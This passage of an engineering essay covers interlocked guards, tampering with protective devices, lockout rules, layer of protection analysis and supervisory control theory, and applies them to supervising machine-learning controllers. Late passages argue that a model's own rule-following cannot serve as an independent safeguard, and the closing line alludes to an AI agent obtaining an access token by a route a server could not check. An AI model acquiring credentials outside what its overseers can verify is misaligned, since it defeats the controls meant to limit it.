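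ISO's order resembles NIOSH's hierarchy but applies to the machine's manufacturer. A plant manager who has already bought a machine may have little choice except to write a procedure. The manufacturer usually had other options, and under ISO's order it must try them before relying on the manager's procedure.

### An interlocked guard, from switch to motor

An interlocked guard belongs to the second step. Take a hinged door in front of a motor-driven cutter. Two standards apply to it. ISO 14119, most recently revised in 2024, covers the device that senses whether the guard is open and how to choose it. ISO 13849-1, revised in 2023, covers the parts of the control system that carry out safety functions. A common arrangement works as follows:

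1. Someone opens the door. A cam on the hinge presses a position switch and forces its contacts apart. The linkage is rigid, so the contacts separate even if they have lightly welded together.
2. The open contacts interrupt a signal to a safety relay, a device that monitors the switch. There are two separate circuits, and the loss of either signal is enough.
3. The relay cuts the current to the coils of two contactors, which are heavy electrically operated switches in the motor's power supply.
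4. Springs pull the contactors open. They are wired in series, so if one sticks, the other still cuts the power.
5. The motor loses its supply, and the cutter coasts or brakes to a halt.
6. Before any restart, the relay checks a small auxiliary contact on each contactor. If one has stuck, the relay stays off.
7. Once the door is shut, someone presses a reset button and then gives a separate start command. Shutting the door does not restart the motor by itself.

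Control circuits are duplicated because of ISO 13849-1, which sorts them into categories. In category 3, no single fault may cause the loss of the safety function. The standard also grades the function's reliability in five performance levels, from a to e, based on how often a dangerous failure is likely to occur.

The interlock prevents the operator from powering the cutter's motor through the normal controls while the door is open. If he presses the start button, the contactors stay open, so the motor gets no power. He can still open the door while the cutter is turning, unless the machine also has guard locking, a bolt that holds the door shut until the movement has stopped. ISO 14119 calls for guard locking where a person could otherwise reach the hazard before the machine stops.

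| State of the machine | Pressing start | Opening the door |
|---|---|---|
| Door open | No effect | Already open |
| Door shut, relay not reset | No effect | Possible |
| Door shut, relay reset, motor stopped | Motor starts | Possible |
| Cutter moving, interlock only | No further effect | Possible; it cuts the power, and the cutter coasts |
| Cutter moving, with guard locking | No further effect | Blocked until the cutter stops |

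The third row includes a dangerous case. If a worker has climbed inside and a colleague shuts the door behind her, the relay registers a closed guard and the colleague can reset and start the machine. The interlock responds to the door's position, which usually, but not always, indicates where people are. It also does not remove other sources of harm, such as compressed air or a raised load, unless the designer has connected those to it.

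An interlock does not replace lockout because it works through the control circuit, and OSHA excludes control-circuit devices from its definition of energy-isolating devices. If an operator has to bypass the guard on a saw to pull out a jammed piece of wood, and the saw could start unexpectedly, OSHA treats the job as servicing and the lockout/tagout rule applies.

### How often people defeat protective devices

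The table describes an interlock that nobody has tampered with. In 2006 the HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, published *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, a study of tampering with protective devices on machines. The study surveyed people with knowledge of safety in metalworking firms and estimated from their answers that about 37 per cent of the protective devices on metalworking machines had been defeated, permanently or some of the time. It also attributed about a quarter of accidents at these machines to such tampering.

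People mostly tampered with the devices to work faster, see the workpiece better or avoid repeated interruptions, and some managers tolerated it. Tampering was most common during setting up, adjusting and fault-finding, when workers needed to watch a movement closely and designers had often provided no safe way to do so.

The 37 per cent figure is an estimate by respondents, and nobody checked it by inspecting a random sample of machines. It also covers one industry twenty years ago and counts devices that people defeated only briefly along with those they disabled for good. Even half that rate would seriously undermine the assumption that an engineered control removes an action permanently. But the figure does not show that warnings would have worked better, because the study did not measure how often the same workers ignored signs. Workers who defeat an interlock to save a few minutes are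 also unlikely to be kept out by a notice.

ISO 14119 includes guidance on reducing the incentive to defeat an interlock. The designer lists the tasks people will perform on the machine, such as setting up, changing tools and clearing jams, and considers whether they can do each one with the interlock working. The designer then considers what a worker would gain by defeating the device, such as speed, a better view or fewer trips to the reset button. If there is an incentive, the first remedy is to change the machine to remove that incentive.

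If some incentive to defeat the interlock remains, the designer makes defeat more difficult. ISO focuses on reasonably foreseeable defeat, by hand or with readily available objects such as a screwdriver, coin, wire or tape. The designer can mount the switch out of reach or fix it with non-removable screws. A simple magnetic switch may accept any suitable magnet, so ISO also describes coded switches that respond only to a matching actuator. The control system can also check for implausible signals, such as a door that registers as closed for a whole shift even though tool changes required opening it.

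### Authorised bypasses

Some jobs cannot be done with every safeguard active. A technician may need to see a mechanism move before she can adjust it, so plants need a way to suspend a control while keeping some protection.

One solution is to build the bypass into the machine. The EU's Machinery Directive of 2006 allows a machine to run with a guard open if the operator selects a special mode on a lockable selector. Selecting this mode must disable all the others. Dangerous movements may occur only while the operator keeps a control pressed, and only in conditions of reduced risk, such as low speed. The technician may work with the guard open, but the machine still will not run at full speed.

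For testing and positioning, OSHA's lockout rule allows workers to remove their locks temporarily, in a fixed order. They clear away tools, move everyone out of the area, take off the locks, apply power and run the test. They must then cut the power and refit the locks before resuming work. During the test the machine is briefly live, and following the sequence protects people.

Chemical plants often use a written bypass permit, which typically lists the device, the reason for disabling it, the substitute protection, who approved it and when it expires. IEC 61511, the process industry's standard on safety systems, requires such procedures, along with compensating measures while the bypass lasts. The weak point is the end of the job, when someone has to remember to restore the device. The expiry time on a permit is therefore itself a rule, unlike a timer that switches the protection back on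 automatically.

### The rules behind a lock

Even if nobody bypasses a padlock, its protection depends on rules about who may use the key. OSHA requires the employee who applied a lock to remove it in person. If he is unavailable, the employer may direct its removal under a documented procedure. The employer must verify that he is not at the site, make all reasonable efforts to contact him, and make sure he knows the lock is gone before he resumes work there. OSHA's *29 CFR 1910.147, the Control of Hazardous Energy (Lockout/Tagout)* (1990), archived guidance for inspectors, adds that nobody may fit a personal lock on another employee's behalf.

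For a large crew, the guidance allows one lock on each isolating device, with the keys in a lockbox. Each worker then puts a personal lock or tag on the box. If they all use locks, nobody can reach the keys until the last worker has finished and removed hers. But a foreman can still cut the locks at the end of a shift, and a worker can fail to fit one in the first place, so one might conclude that a lock is just another rule.

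Locks and tags still differ in who has to follow the rule and what it takes to break it. A tag on the steam valve protects the fitter only if everyone who can reach the wheel obeys it, whereas a lock depends on the few people who have a key or are prepared to fetch bolt cutters. A passer-by who can't read English, or who mistakes one valve for another, may open a tagged valve without knowing he is breaking a rule, but he can't open a locked one that way. He would have to stop, find a tool and deliberately remove the lock, and by then he could hardly think he was doing something routine.

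This difference is one of degree and depends on the device. The steel plate across the steam pipe has no lock, yet OSHA accepts such bolted plates as lockout devices. It reasoned that the wrenches needed to remove one are comparable to bolt cutters and that undoing the bolts takes longer than cutting a lock. Each worker also hangs a tag on the plate so that the others know who is still at work. An interlock that a spare magnet can defeat is much closer to a tag if the machine's operator has a magnet and a reason to use it. It still protects someone who opens the door absent-mindedly, unless the magnet is already taped in place.

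### Self-evolving machines and EU law

The standards discussed so far assume that a designer knows what the control system will do. Machine learning weakens that assumption, particularly if the system keeps learning after it is sold. The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230), which is due to replace the 2006 directive in January 2027, sets safety requirements for control systems that have fully or partly "self-evolving" behaviour or logic and operate with some autonomy. These systems must not cause the machine to act outside its defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

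This requirement specifies a result and leaves the means to the manufacturer. A fence or a conventional speed limiter could keep a vehicle inside its area, and in principle so could a learned tendency to stay there. *Safe machines with – or despite – artificial intelligence* (Mattiuzzo, Vock and colleagues, 2021) discusses how an engineer might choose between them. The paper, written by people from two German occupational safety bodies, covers the Commission's proposal and predates the final text. It sorts learning systems by whether the learned decisions can affect safety and, if so, whether engineers have proven methods for assessing them.

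In their easiest case, a robot learns better ways to load a pallet, but the machine's design holds it to fixed limits on size and weight. Even here, learning can affect safety indirectly. They also describe a laser cutter that learns how to lift finished parts out of a metal sheet, behind guards that keep people away. If its experiments cause more jams, workers will have to open the guards more often than the designer allowed for. The risk assessment therefore has to set a limit on how often people need access, and the learned strategies must stay within it.

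The article's clearest comparison is between two versions of a driverless transport vehicle that operates in a marked area people can enter. Both versions learn their own routes. In the first, sensors and conventionally programmed speed adjustment prevent collisions, and Mattiuzzo and colleagues consider this consistent with the directive. The second also learns how to adjust its speed, using a method that nobody can interpret and that keeps changing in use. Although this version need not create any new hazard, they consider it unacceptable for now because no proven method exists for assessing how reliable its speed adjustment is.

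Mattiuzzo and colleagues accept some uses of machine learning. They accept a simple decision-tree program that shuts down a die-casting plant when its sensors malfunction, because engineers can examine the program and it stops learning before it goes into use. They also accept a system that keeps learning and sounds an alarm when someone enters a danger zone, as long as the guards are adequate without it. The alarm is a warning that supplements the restraint provided by the guards, which is consistent with the role of warnings in ISO 12100.

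The EU's AI Act was going to impose further duties for AI in safety components, including requirements on data governance and quality management. The Digital Omnibus on AI, agreed in May 2026 and now in force, removed machinery and its AI safety components from the part of the Act that would have applied those duties directly. According to an opinion piece from the European Trade Union Confederation in Social Europe, the European Commission has until August 2028 to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. In the meantime, manufacturers can use standards developed under the AI Act. The official aim was to keep the two laws from duplicating each other.

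The confederation objects that standards can explain how to meet a legal duty but cannot create one. Its example is a forklift that uses AI to detect people and apply the brakes. If the system misses someone, the driver may have no record showing whether the sensors, the training data or the AI was at fault. The concern is reasonable, but the piece overstates the gap when it claims that the Machinery Regulation has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. The Regulation's movement-space requirement applies to self-evolving systems, and an outside body must assess safety components that rely on this kind of machine learning. The Omnibus removed the AI Act's duties for such products before they began to apply. The delegated act still has to settle how much a manufacturer must prove about the data and testing behind an AI brake before a driver depends on it.

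## How much risk reduction a rule can be credited with

OSHA and ISO prefer a restraint to a warning, but neither puts a figure on how much safer the restraint is. Analysts at oil refineries and chemical plants do use figures. They estimate how often each safeguard will fail when needed, then calculate how often to expect an accident. A written prohibition normally gets no figure of its own in this calculation, but it does affect one of the other figures.

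### Safety functions and integrity levels

IEC 61508 is the general standard on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on electrical, electronic or programmable equipment working correctly. IEC 61511 applies the same approach to process plants. Both are built around the safety function, an action that brings a plant to a safe state, or keeps it there, when a particular hazardous event threatens. For example, a safety function might close a tank's inlet valve when the tank is 95 per cent full. A sensor measures the level, a logic solver (a small dedicated computer) compares it with the limit, and the valve closes. Kenexis's *Layer of Protection Analysis (LOPA)*, a training course from an engineering consultancy, calls such a system the "last line of defense" and distinguishes it from the basic control system that runs the plant from minute to minute.

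The standards grade a safety function by its probability of failure on demand (PFD), the chance that it does not work when the plant needs it. There are four safety integrity levels (SILs):

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 |

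The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the PFD, so a function that fails once in 100 demands cuts the accident frequency a hundredfold. These bands apply to functions that a plant needs about once a year at most. For functions in constant use, IEC 61508 uses the number of dangerous failures per hour instead. It also sets requirements for how engineers specify, design and test the function, because hardware failure rates do not cover mistakes in the specification or the software.

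Only functions that equipment performs can have a safety integrity level (SIL). To compare a shutdown valve with a worker's action, analysts need a method that covers both.

### Layer of protection analysis

The usual method is layer of protection analysis (LOPA), which several chemical companies developed in the 1990s. The Center for Chemical Process Safety (CCPS), part of the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, published the first textbook on it in 2001. *Key Issues After 30 Years of Implementing LOPA* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026), co-written by two of the textbook's principal authors, reviews the method's use since then. It describes LOPA as an order-of-magnitude estimate of the risk of one scenario, meaning one cause that leads to one consequence.

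The analyst starts with the initiating event, which is the failure or mistake that begins the sequence, and multiplies its yearly frequency by the PFD of each protection layer:

accident frequency = initiating frequency × PFD₁ × PFD₂ × … × PFDₙ

Suppose a supplier's tanker delivers solvent to a plant once a month. The tanker carries more than the storage tank can take, so the plant's procedure forbids the driver to pump past a marked level. If he does, the tank may overflow, and the vapour could catch fire and kill someone. Kenexis gives 0.1 a year, or once in ten years, as a typical frequency for a human error with one opportunity a month. When the level passes the mark, an alarm sounds in the control room, and one of the plant's own operators can close a valve to stop the delivery. The typical PFD for such a response is 0.1. If she does not act, an automatic shutdown with its own sensor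 and valve closes the line, with a PFD of 0.01. The result is:

0.1 a year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year

That is one overflow in 10,000 years. Companies set their own targets. The sample targets in Kenexis's course allow 0.0001 a year for a severe injury and 0.00001 for a single death. The plant's protection is too weak to meet the target for a single death by a factor of ten.

### Why "the procedure forbids it" adds nothing

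A manager might point out that the procedure already forbids pumping past the mark and that drivers usually obey it. If the analyst added the rule to the calculation as a fourth figure, with a PFD of 0.1, the result would fall to 0.00001 and the plant would meet its target without spending anything.

The analyst should refuse, because the initiating frequency already includes the effect of the rule. At twelve deliveries a year, 0.1 errors a year means that about one delivery in 120 goes wrong, so the figure describes drivers who know the rule and nearly always follow it. *LOPA and Human Reliability* (Bridges and Clark, 2011) gives about 0.01 errors per task where the procedure, training and working conditions are all good, or 0.12 errors a year for twelve deliveries. It also assumes that people will always get a step wrong if the written procedure leaves it out. On that deliberately pessimistic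 assumption, a plant without the rule would have twelve errors a year, so the initiating frequency already credits the rule with about a hundredfold reduction. The manager is asking to count part of that reduction twice.

The rule also fails the test of independence. Each figure in the formula should be the chance that a layer fails given that the initiating event has happened and the earlier layers have failed. LOPA uses the layer's ordinary PFD instead, which is correct only if the layer's failures are independent of the initiating event and of the other layers. Here the initiating event is a driver pumping past the mark, so the rule has already failed every time the sequence begins. Its PFD under that condition is 1, and including it leaves the result at 0.0001.

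One might reply that the driver could remember the rule a minute later and stop the pump. Analysts do not give credit for that either. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, explain that whatever caused the first error may persist: the operator may be tired, ill, distracted, overloaded or badly instructed. ("IPL" stands for independent protection layer.)

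So a rule can earn credit, but only in the initiating frequency. Bridges and Clark reproduce estimates from a handbook on human reliability in nuclear plants, whose main author was Alan Swain. They give the chance that a worker leaves out one item of a task:

| How the worker uses the procedure | Ten items or fewer | More than ten items |
|---|---|---|
| Ticks off each item correctly | 0.001 | 0.003 |
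| Follows it without ticking items off | 0.003 | 0.01 |
| Has a written procedure but does not use it | 0.05 | 0.05 |

By these estimates, following a written procedure reduces omissions by a factor of between 5 and 50, and ticking off the items accounts for about a factor of three in the larger reductions. But the figures assume good working conditions, and Bridges and Clark warn that poor control of a single factor, such as fatigue, can multiply errors by 3 to 50. They put the error rate at roughly 0.2 per step during the March 2005 start-up at BP's Texas City refinery, which ended in an explosion that killed 15 people. They therefore want plants to collect their own data. One site that did so recorded seven errors in 17 start-ups, or about 0.007 per step.

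The manager in the example could introduce a checklist and, if records later showed fewer errors, claim a lower initiating frequency. A threefold improvement would still leave the plant short of its target. A mechanical float valve that shut the inlet and shared no parts with the other layers could provide the missing tenfold risk reduction. Better still, the plant could order smaller loads, so the tanker never carried more than the tank had room for.

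### What qualifies as an independent protection layer

In hazard studies, a safeguard is any device, system or action that would probably interrupt the chain of events after an initiating cause, or reduce the damage. AIChE's *Analyzing Loss-Of-Containment Scenarios with Typical Preventive Safeguards* takes this definition from a CCPS guideline. LOPA gives credit only to safeguards that meet stricter conditions. Kenexis lists four:

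- *Specificity.* Engineers designed the layer to prevent the hazard in question.
- *Independence.* It works regardless of what caused the event and of whether the other layers have failed.
- *Dependability.* It reduces the risk at least tenfold.
- *Auditability.* Someone can check that it works and keep records of the results.

Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA* gives a longer list of seven attributes from CCPS: independence, functionality, integrity, reliability, auditability, access security and management of change. The last two concern who can alter the layer and how the company approves alterations. A plant meets them partly through administrative controls, such as rules about who may reprogram an automatic shutdown.

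Whether a safeguard qualifies depends on the scenario. Primatech gives the example of a protection layer that needs a utility, such as electricity or cooling water. The layer can be credited in many accident scenarios, but not in one that begins with the loss of that utility.

CCPS's 2001 textbook lists safeguards that analysts do not usually count as independent layers, including training, procedures, signs, communications, and normal testing and maintenance. Kenexis also tells its students not to count training or preventive maintenance as a layer. Most of these measures affect figures elsewhere in the calculation. Maintenance, for example, keeps the shutdown valve's PFD at 0.01, and without it the analyst would have to raise that figure. Adding maintenance as a separate layer would count it twice, just as adding the procedure would.

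### When a person's response earns credit

The control-room operator in the example can make mistakes, just as the driver can, but she earns a factor of ten because her task begins after his mistake, with a signal that he does not control. Bridges and colleagues think many companies are too reluctant to count such responses. Instruments can fail too, and a person can recognise a false alarm and avoid a needless shutdown.

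To credit an operator's response to an alarm, Kenexis requires a signal that gets her attention, since she might not look at a reading on a screen. Someone must always be present where the alarm sounds, and the plant must have a procedure for the response and train people in it. The operator also needs enough time, which Kenexis puts at about 20 minutes. Bridges and colleagues accept more than ten minutes if she has to go out into the plant, and more than five if she can do everything from the control room. The time runs from when the level reaches the alarm setting to when no action can prevent the accident. It has to cover noticing the alarm, working out the cause and completing the response. If the solvent tank would overflow eight minutes after the alarm and the only valve were beside the tank, her response would get no credit.

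An operator must also be physically able to carry out the required action. Bridges and Clark note that some manual valves take several operators more than an hour to close.

The conditions for claiming this credit include written instructions. Bridges and colleagues require a troubleshooting guide for each response, which covers what to do immediately, how to tell whether the alarm is real, and how to find and fix the cause. Every operator who might be on duty must train on it, including those who cover for illness and holidays. Unlike "Do not pump past the mark", the guide tells a particular person what to do when a particular alarm sounds.

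The operator must also be independent of whoever made the mistake. Bridges and colleagues allow an analyst to count a work group, such as one shift of operators, only once in a scenario. Bridges and Clark include the group's supervisors, because colleagues quickly learn to trust each other and stop checking. They think maintenance and operations staff usually know each other too well to count as separate groups. In the example, the driver works for another company, and the plant's operator has good reason to watch for his mistakes. If the plant's own shift did the unloading, the alarm response would normally lose its credit, and the calculated frequency would rise to 0.001 a year, a hundred times the target. Bridges and Clark normally allow exceptions, for example where the alarm keeps repeating while there is still time to act.

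### Testing the response

A company cannot claim a PFD of 0.1 just because it has a procedure and a training programme. Bridges and Clark reject that claim explicitly and want evidence that people respond correctly at least nine times in ten. In their 2026 paper on human layers, Bridges and colleagues describe four ways of validating a figure, from weakest to strongest:

1. *Expert judgment.* Experienced people review the figure.
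2. *Generic data.* The analyst compares it with published industry values.
3. *Prediction.* The analyst calculates it from the features of the task.
4. *Site-specific data.* The plant measures how its own operators perform.

In simple cases, expert judgment is enough to justify a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.1. Operators must have at least 15 minutes to respond, explicit criteria and instructions for the response, and feedback that shows whether their action is working. The response must not require several people. If any of these conditions isn't met, the plant has to calculate or measure the PFD.

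Bridges and Clark estimate the probability of human error in responding to a high-temperature alarm on a tank of monomer, a chemical that can react out of control. They start with an error probability of 0.01 and multiply it by 1.57 because the alarm is rare, by 6 for stress, by 5 because people in different places must talk to each other, and by 0.1 because they can soon see whether the action has worked. The result is 0.047, which they round up to 0.1. If one person could do everything from the control room and watch the result on video, the 0.047 would fall about tenfold, to about 0.005, without any change to the wording of the instructions.

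Three chemical plants in the United States, Canada and Malaysia ran drills to measure operator response directly. A supervisor or engineer handed a randomly chosen operator a card that described an alarm, then timed the response. In 98 drills covering 12 kinds of response, every operator did the right thing in time. Average response times ranged from 2 to 7 minutes, against limits of 10 to 30 minutes.

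These results are encouraging, but the drills did not test whether operators would notice the alarm, and a real emergency is more stressful. Bridges and Clark therefore suggest doubling the observed error rate. Doubling does not change an observed rate of zero, though, and a small number of drills can miss a substantial failure rate. At the usual 95 per cent level, five drills without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 45 per cent. For all 98 drills together, the limit is about 3 per cent, or 6 per cent after doubling. The plants' data therefore support a PFD of 0.1 only if the operators and alarms are similar enough for their results to be pooled, which the plants believed they were.

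Pooling also makes testing practical. A site with 20 operators and 130 alarms has 2,600 combinations to test, which would take about 430 hours a year at ten minutes each. Bridges and Clark calculate that a random sample of 131 is enough if all the combinations are comparable. After the adjustment for stress, every human layer in the group would lose its credit if four tests in that sample failed.

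### What LOPA's originators have learned

In their review of 30 years of LOPA, Bridges and colleagues complain that companies often copy a PFD from a table without checking that the safeguard achieves it on their own site. They say the PFD must account for everything that could stop the safeguard working, including human error.

Their best example is the relief valve, which opens to release excess pressure. Plants often fit a second valve, called a block valve, beside it so that staff can isolate it for maintenance. If someone leaves the block valve closed, the relief valve can't protect anything, so plants attach a tag showing that the block valve must stay open. In studies by several companies, the relief valve itself had a PFD of between 0.001 and 0.02, but the chance of finding a block valve wrongly closed, even with the tag in place, was about 0.01 to 0.04. The committee that wrote a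 later CCPS guideline therefore set the PFD of the whole arrangement at 0.1. A site can claim a lower PFD if an independent audit shows that fewer than 0.5 per cent of the block valves are wrongly closed, or if it installs something more reliable than a tag, such as a key system that prevents start-up until the valves are open.

This is one of the few cases in which companies have measured a tagged rule and the device it protects on the same scale. People followed the rule 96 to 99 per cent of the time, which is good by most standards, but the rule still often failed more frequently than the relief valve. The rule could therefore determine how much protection the plant had.

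Bridges and colleagues make the same point about automatic shutdowns. The standards' method for calculating a safety integrity level (SIL) counts the instruments but leaves out the chance that someone has left the system in bypass. Including that chance can reduce a function from SIL 3 to SIL 1.

They also warn against trusting the final number. Most of the inputs are uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction, and the errors may not cancel, because the same managers are responsible for every layer and may neglect them all at once. They consider any calculated risk below 0.0001 a year meaningless. As evidence, they cite nuclear power, where analysts predicted one core meltdown per million reactor-years and there have been five to eight in about 9,000. That thousandfold gap is probably exaggerated, because three of the eight meltdowns are unpublished and the best-known early American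 study, from 1975, predicted about one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. The other five meltdowns are still about ten times as many as that study predicted.

On this view, nobody could confirm that the solvent tank meets a target of 0.00001. Bridges and colleagues would still use LOPA to compare options, such as a float valve and a reworded procedure. (They work for a consultancy that carries out these studies, but they argue for doing far fewer of them, so self-interest hardly explains their doubts.)

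### Does the evidence support the hierarchy of controls?

NIOSH's hierarchy places engineering controls above administrative ones. LOPA's usual credits match this ranking only roughly. In Kenexis's table, an operator's response to an alarm has a probability of failure on demand of 0.1, the same as a pair of check valves or a SIL 1 shutdown, while a spring-loaded relief valve has one of 0.01. But these figures are conventions, so they can't be used to test the hierarchy.

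The broadest test is a systematic review by Dyreborg, Lipscomb and colleagues (2022), *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*. They collected 100 studies of 120 interventions, from information campaigns and training to new equipment and legislation. Engineering controls reduced injuries more than other interventions, particularly where workers did not have to decide to use them. Measures aimed at a whole group or organisation worked better than attempts to change individuals' behaviour. Legislation and enforcement also reduced injuries, but by less.

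The review supports the order of the third and fourth levels, with some reservations. It did not compare all five of NIOSH's levels, most kinds of intervention had only a few studies, and the studies differed too much for the reviewers to combine them all statistically. The studies also tested different measures against different hazards, so part of the advantage of engineering controls may come from the kinds of accident they address.

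Evidence on individual devices is more mixed. *Devices for preventing percutaneous exposure injuries caused by needles in healthcare personnel* (Reddy, Lavoie and colleagues, 2017) reviewed trials of needles with built-in protection against injury. Most of the evidence was of low or very low quality, and the results for blood-collection devices were inconsistent. Intravenous devices that protect automatically seemed to reduce injuries, whereas those that the nurse has to activate may have increased contact with blood. Both kinds are engineering controls in NIOSH's terms. In both reviews, a measure's effect seems to depend on whether it needs the worker's cooperation, and this was also NIOSH's main reason for the order.

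### Learned components and separate limits

All these figures depend on knowing how a safeguard can fail. This is difficult for machine learning, in which a program derives its behaviour from data instead of from rules an engineer wrote. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 recommends against using AI to correct faults in functions at SIL 2 and above. ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report that covers the subject in more detail and gives guidance rather than requirements.

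TR 5469 leaves open the use of a learned component inside a safety function. It also covers conventional safety functions that protect equipment under AI control, and AI tools that help engineers design safety functions. It accepts that engineers can show a model meets functional safety requirements where the model rests on a scientific relationship they understand. But people often use machine learning because they lack that understanding, and then the model's behaviour is hard to explain and its performance is hard to guarantee. The report sorts AI technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are sufficient for the first. For the second, engineers can identify additional methods that fill the gaps, and for the third, no adequate methods are known.

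ISO and IEC are developing a successor to TR 5469, the technical specification TS 22440, in three parts. *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 1* is subtitled "Requirements", so it should go further than the guidance in TR 5469. Part 2 is to contain guidance, and ISO/IEC's proposed scope for it again includes conventional safety functions that protect a system using AI. Part 3, which will give examples, was still a committee draft in April 2026, when ISO/IEC closed the comment period.

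TR 5469's measures include a supervision function that keeps a system's behaviour within safe limits. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for Britain's nuclear regulator, explains why engineers tend to put such limits in a separate, simpler system. If a conventional program could check whether the AI's output was correct, the plant could use that program instead of the AI. But a conventional device can often check whether the output is *safe*, which is easier. A mechanical stop can prevent a valve from opening beyond a certain flow, whatever position the AI requests.

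In LOPA's terms, the learned controller's errors are then initiating events, like the driver's, and the mechanical stop is a layer whose PFD engineers can estimate from ordinary data. If the same model both controlled the valve and enforced the limit, one flaw could cause the error and disable the protection, so the analyst could no longer multiply the error frequency by the PFD. The same applies to a language model's obedience to its own instructions, however often it has been measured to obey them. Separation also helps when the AI changes. Adelard notes that retraining can alter a model's behaviour in ways its developers did not intend, so they have to repeat their tests extensively. The evidence for an unchanged mechanical stop remains valid, provided the new model does not place demands on it that the engineers had not allowed for.

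A separate limit works only if engineers can define what is safe. They can do this for one valve, but Adelard considers it much harder when safety depends on many variables at once. Limits that are too tight may also remove the benefit of using AI. Some models output a confidence value, but Adelard advises against treating it as a probability or using it in reliability calculations. Engineers probably cannot list every sequence of actions a fully autonomous system might take and decide which are safe. Without a way to judge a planned sequence, a monitor can respond only after the system reaches an unsafe state, when there may be no time to recover. Adelard therefore expects full autonomy to be acceptable, for now, mainly where the system does not affect safety or where external constraints limit what it can do, as when a robot works in an enclosed space.

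## What it means to remove an action: a formal account

Supervisory control theory can express the difference in kind between a padlock, which takes an action away, and a sign, which only discourages it. Layer of protection analysis can't express this difference, because it gives a relief valve and an operator's response the same kind of figure, a probability of failure on demand. Supervisory control theory comes from the control of industrial plants, and its founding paper is Ramadge and Wonham's *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes* (1987). The definitions below follow their 1989 survey, *The Control of Discrete Event Systems*.

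### Plants, events and supervisors

The theory treats a plant as something that moves from state to state when events happen, such as the arrival of a part, a breakdown or the turning of a valve. The basic version ignores how long events take and how likely they are. It records only which sequences are possible, using an automaton, which consists of:

- Σ, the finite set of events;
- Q, the set of states, with a starting state q₀;
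- δ, a function that gives the next state for each event that can happen in a given state, and is undefined for events that cannot.

L is the set of all finite sequences of events, or histories, that the plant can physically produce from q₀.

Engineers then divide Σ into controllable events (Σc), which they can prevent, and uncontrollable events (Σu), such as a machine breaking down, which they cannot. A supervisor, here a device or program rather than a person, is a function f from histories to sets of events. For each history w, f(w) is the set of events the supervisor enables next, and it must include all of Σu.

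After history w, an event can happen only if the plant's current state allows it and the supervisor enables it. The events that meet both conditions make up the action set:

A(w) = f(w) ∩ Σ(q)

Here q is the state the plant has reached and Σ(q) is the set of events possible in that state. The supervisor enables or disables events, and the plant determines which of the enabled ones takes place, as Reniers and Cai (2024) explain in *Supervisory Control Theory with Event Forcing*. The supervisor can therefore be designed without a theory of why anyone would turn the wheel.

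### The maintenance valve as an automaton

Four events are enough to model the steam pipe. Someone can *open* or *close* the valve, and the fitter can *begin* work with her hands in the pipe or *finish* and leave. Suppose a padlock keeps the valve closed while she works, and a locked cover keeps her out of the pipe while the valve is open.

| State | Possible without locks | Possible with both locks |
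|---|---|---|
| 1. Valve shut, fitter away | open, begin | open, begin |
| 2. Valve open, fitter away | close, begin | close |
| 3. Valve shut, fitter at work | open, finish | finish |
| 4. Valve open, fitter at work | close, finish | The plant never gets here |

The plant starts in state 1, and state 4 is the one that injures her. Let K be the set of histories that never reach state 4. Whether a supervisor can guarantee K depends on a condition called controllability:

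K̄Σu ∩ L ⊆ K̄

K̄ contains every history in K and every beginning of one. K̄Σu contains the sequences made by adding one uncontrollable event to a member of K̄. The condition means that if an uncontrollable event can follow an acceptable history, the result must also be acceptable. *Supervisory Control for Behavior Composition* (2016) explains this more intuitively as the requirement that uncontrollable events must not be able to push the plant outside K. Ramadge and Wonham prove that, when K is not empty, a supervisor can restrict the plant to exactly K if and only if K is controllable and contains every beginning of its own histories.

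With both locks, *open* and *begin* are controllable, and only *close* and *finish* are uncontrollable. Neither of these can take the plant into state 4 from another state, so K is controllable. The supervisor disables *begin* in state 2 and *open* in state 3.

If a sign replaces the padlock, *open* becomes uncontrollable. The history "begin" is acceptable, but *open* can follow it, and "begin, open" ends in state 4. K fails the test, so no supervisor can guarantee K.

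Ramadge and Wonham also show that any K contains a largest controllable part, which is the most freedom a supervisor can allow while guaranteeing safety. If the wheel has only a sign on it, *open* could follow at any moment once the plant is in state 3, so the supervisor must keep the plant out of that state by locking the cover permanently. This prevents scalding, but it also prevents anyone from repairing the pipe. If the cover has no lock, the largest controllable part is empty, and no supervisor can make the plant safe.

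In one of the survey's examples, a cat and a mouse share a maze of five rooms. Each door serves only one of the animals, and the supervisor can shut every door except one of the cat's. The two animals must never meet, and both must always be able to return to their starting rooms. In the least restrictive solution, as soon as one animal leaves its room, the supervisor shuts the other in. If the mouse goes first, it may use only three of the five rooms. It loses some freedom because the supervisor can't shut one of the cat's doors, much as the plant loses its repairs because of the sign.

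Engineers must specify which events are controllable, because the theory does not determine this, and they can get it wrong. A "do not open" sign doesn't move *open* from Σu to Σc. A padlock does so only while it stays on, so a careful model of a plant with bolt cutters would include *cut the lock* as another event. A shut valve can also leak heat, as in the tags-only company's accident. If *leak* is an uncontrollable event in state 3, the padlock is no longer enough to make K controllable, and the plant needs a second barrier such as the steel plate.

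### When the supervisor cannot see everything

So far we have assumed that the supervisor observes every event, but real supervisors often don't. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (2026) restates the theory's result that, in this case, a supervisor can achieve exactly K if and only if K is both controllable and observable. Roughly, K is observable if the supervisor never has to make different decisions after two histories that produce the same observations.

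The interlocked guard on the cutter fails this second test. If a worker climbs inside and a colleague then shuts the door, the relay receives the same signals as if the worker had only looked in and walked away, so it must allow a start in both cases or refuse it in both. Railway's server had a similar problem because it could not check how the PocketOS agent had got its token.

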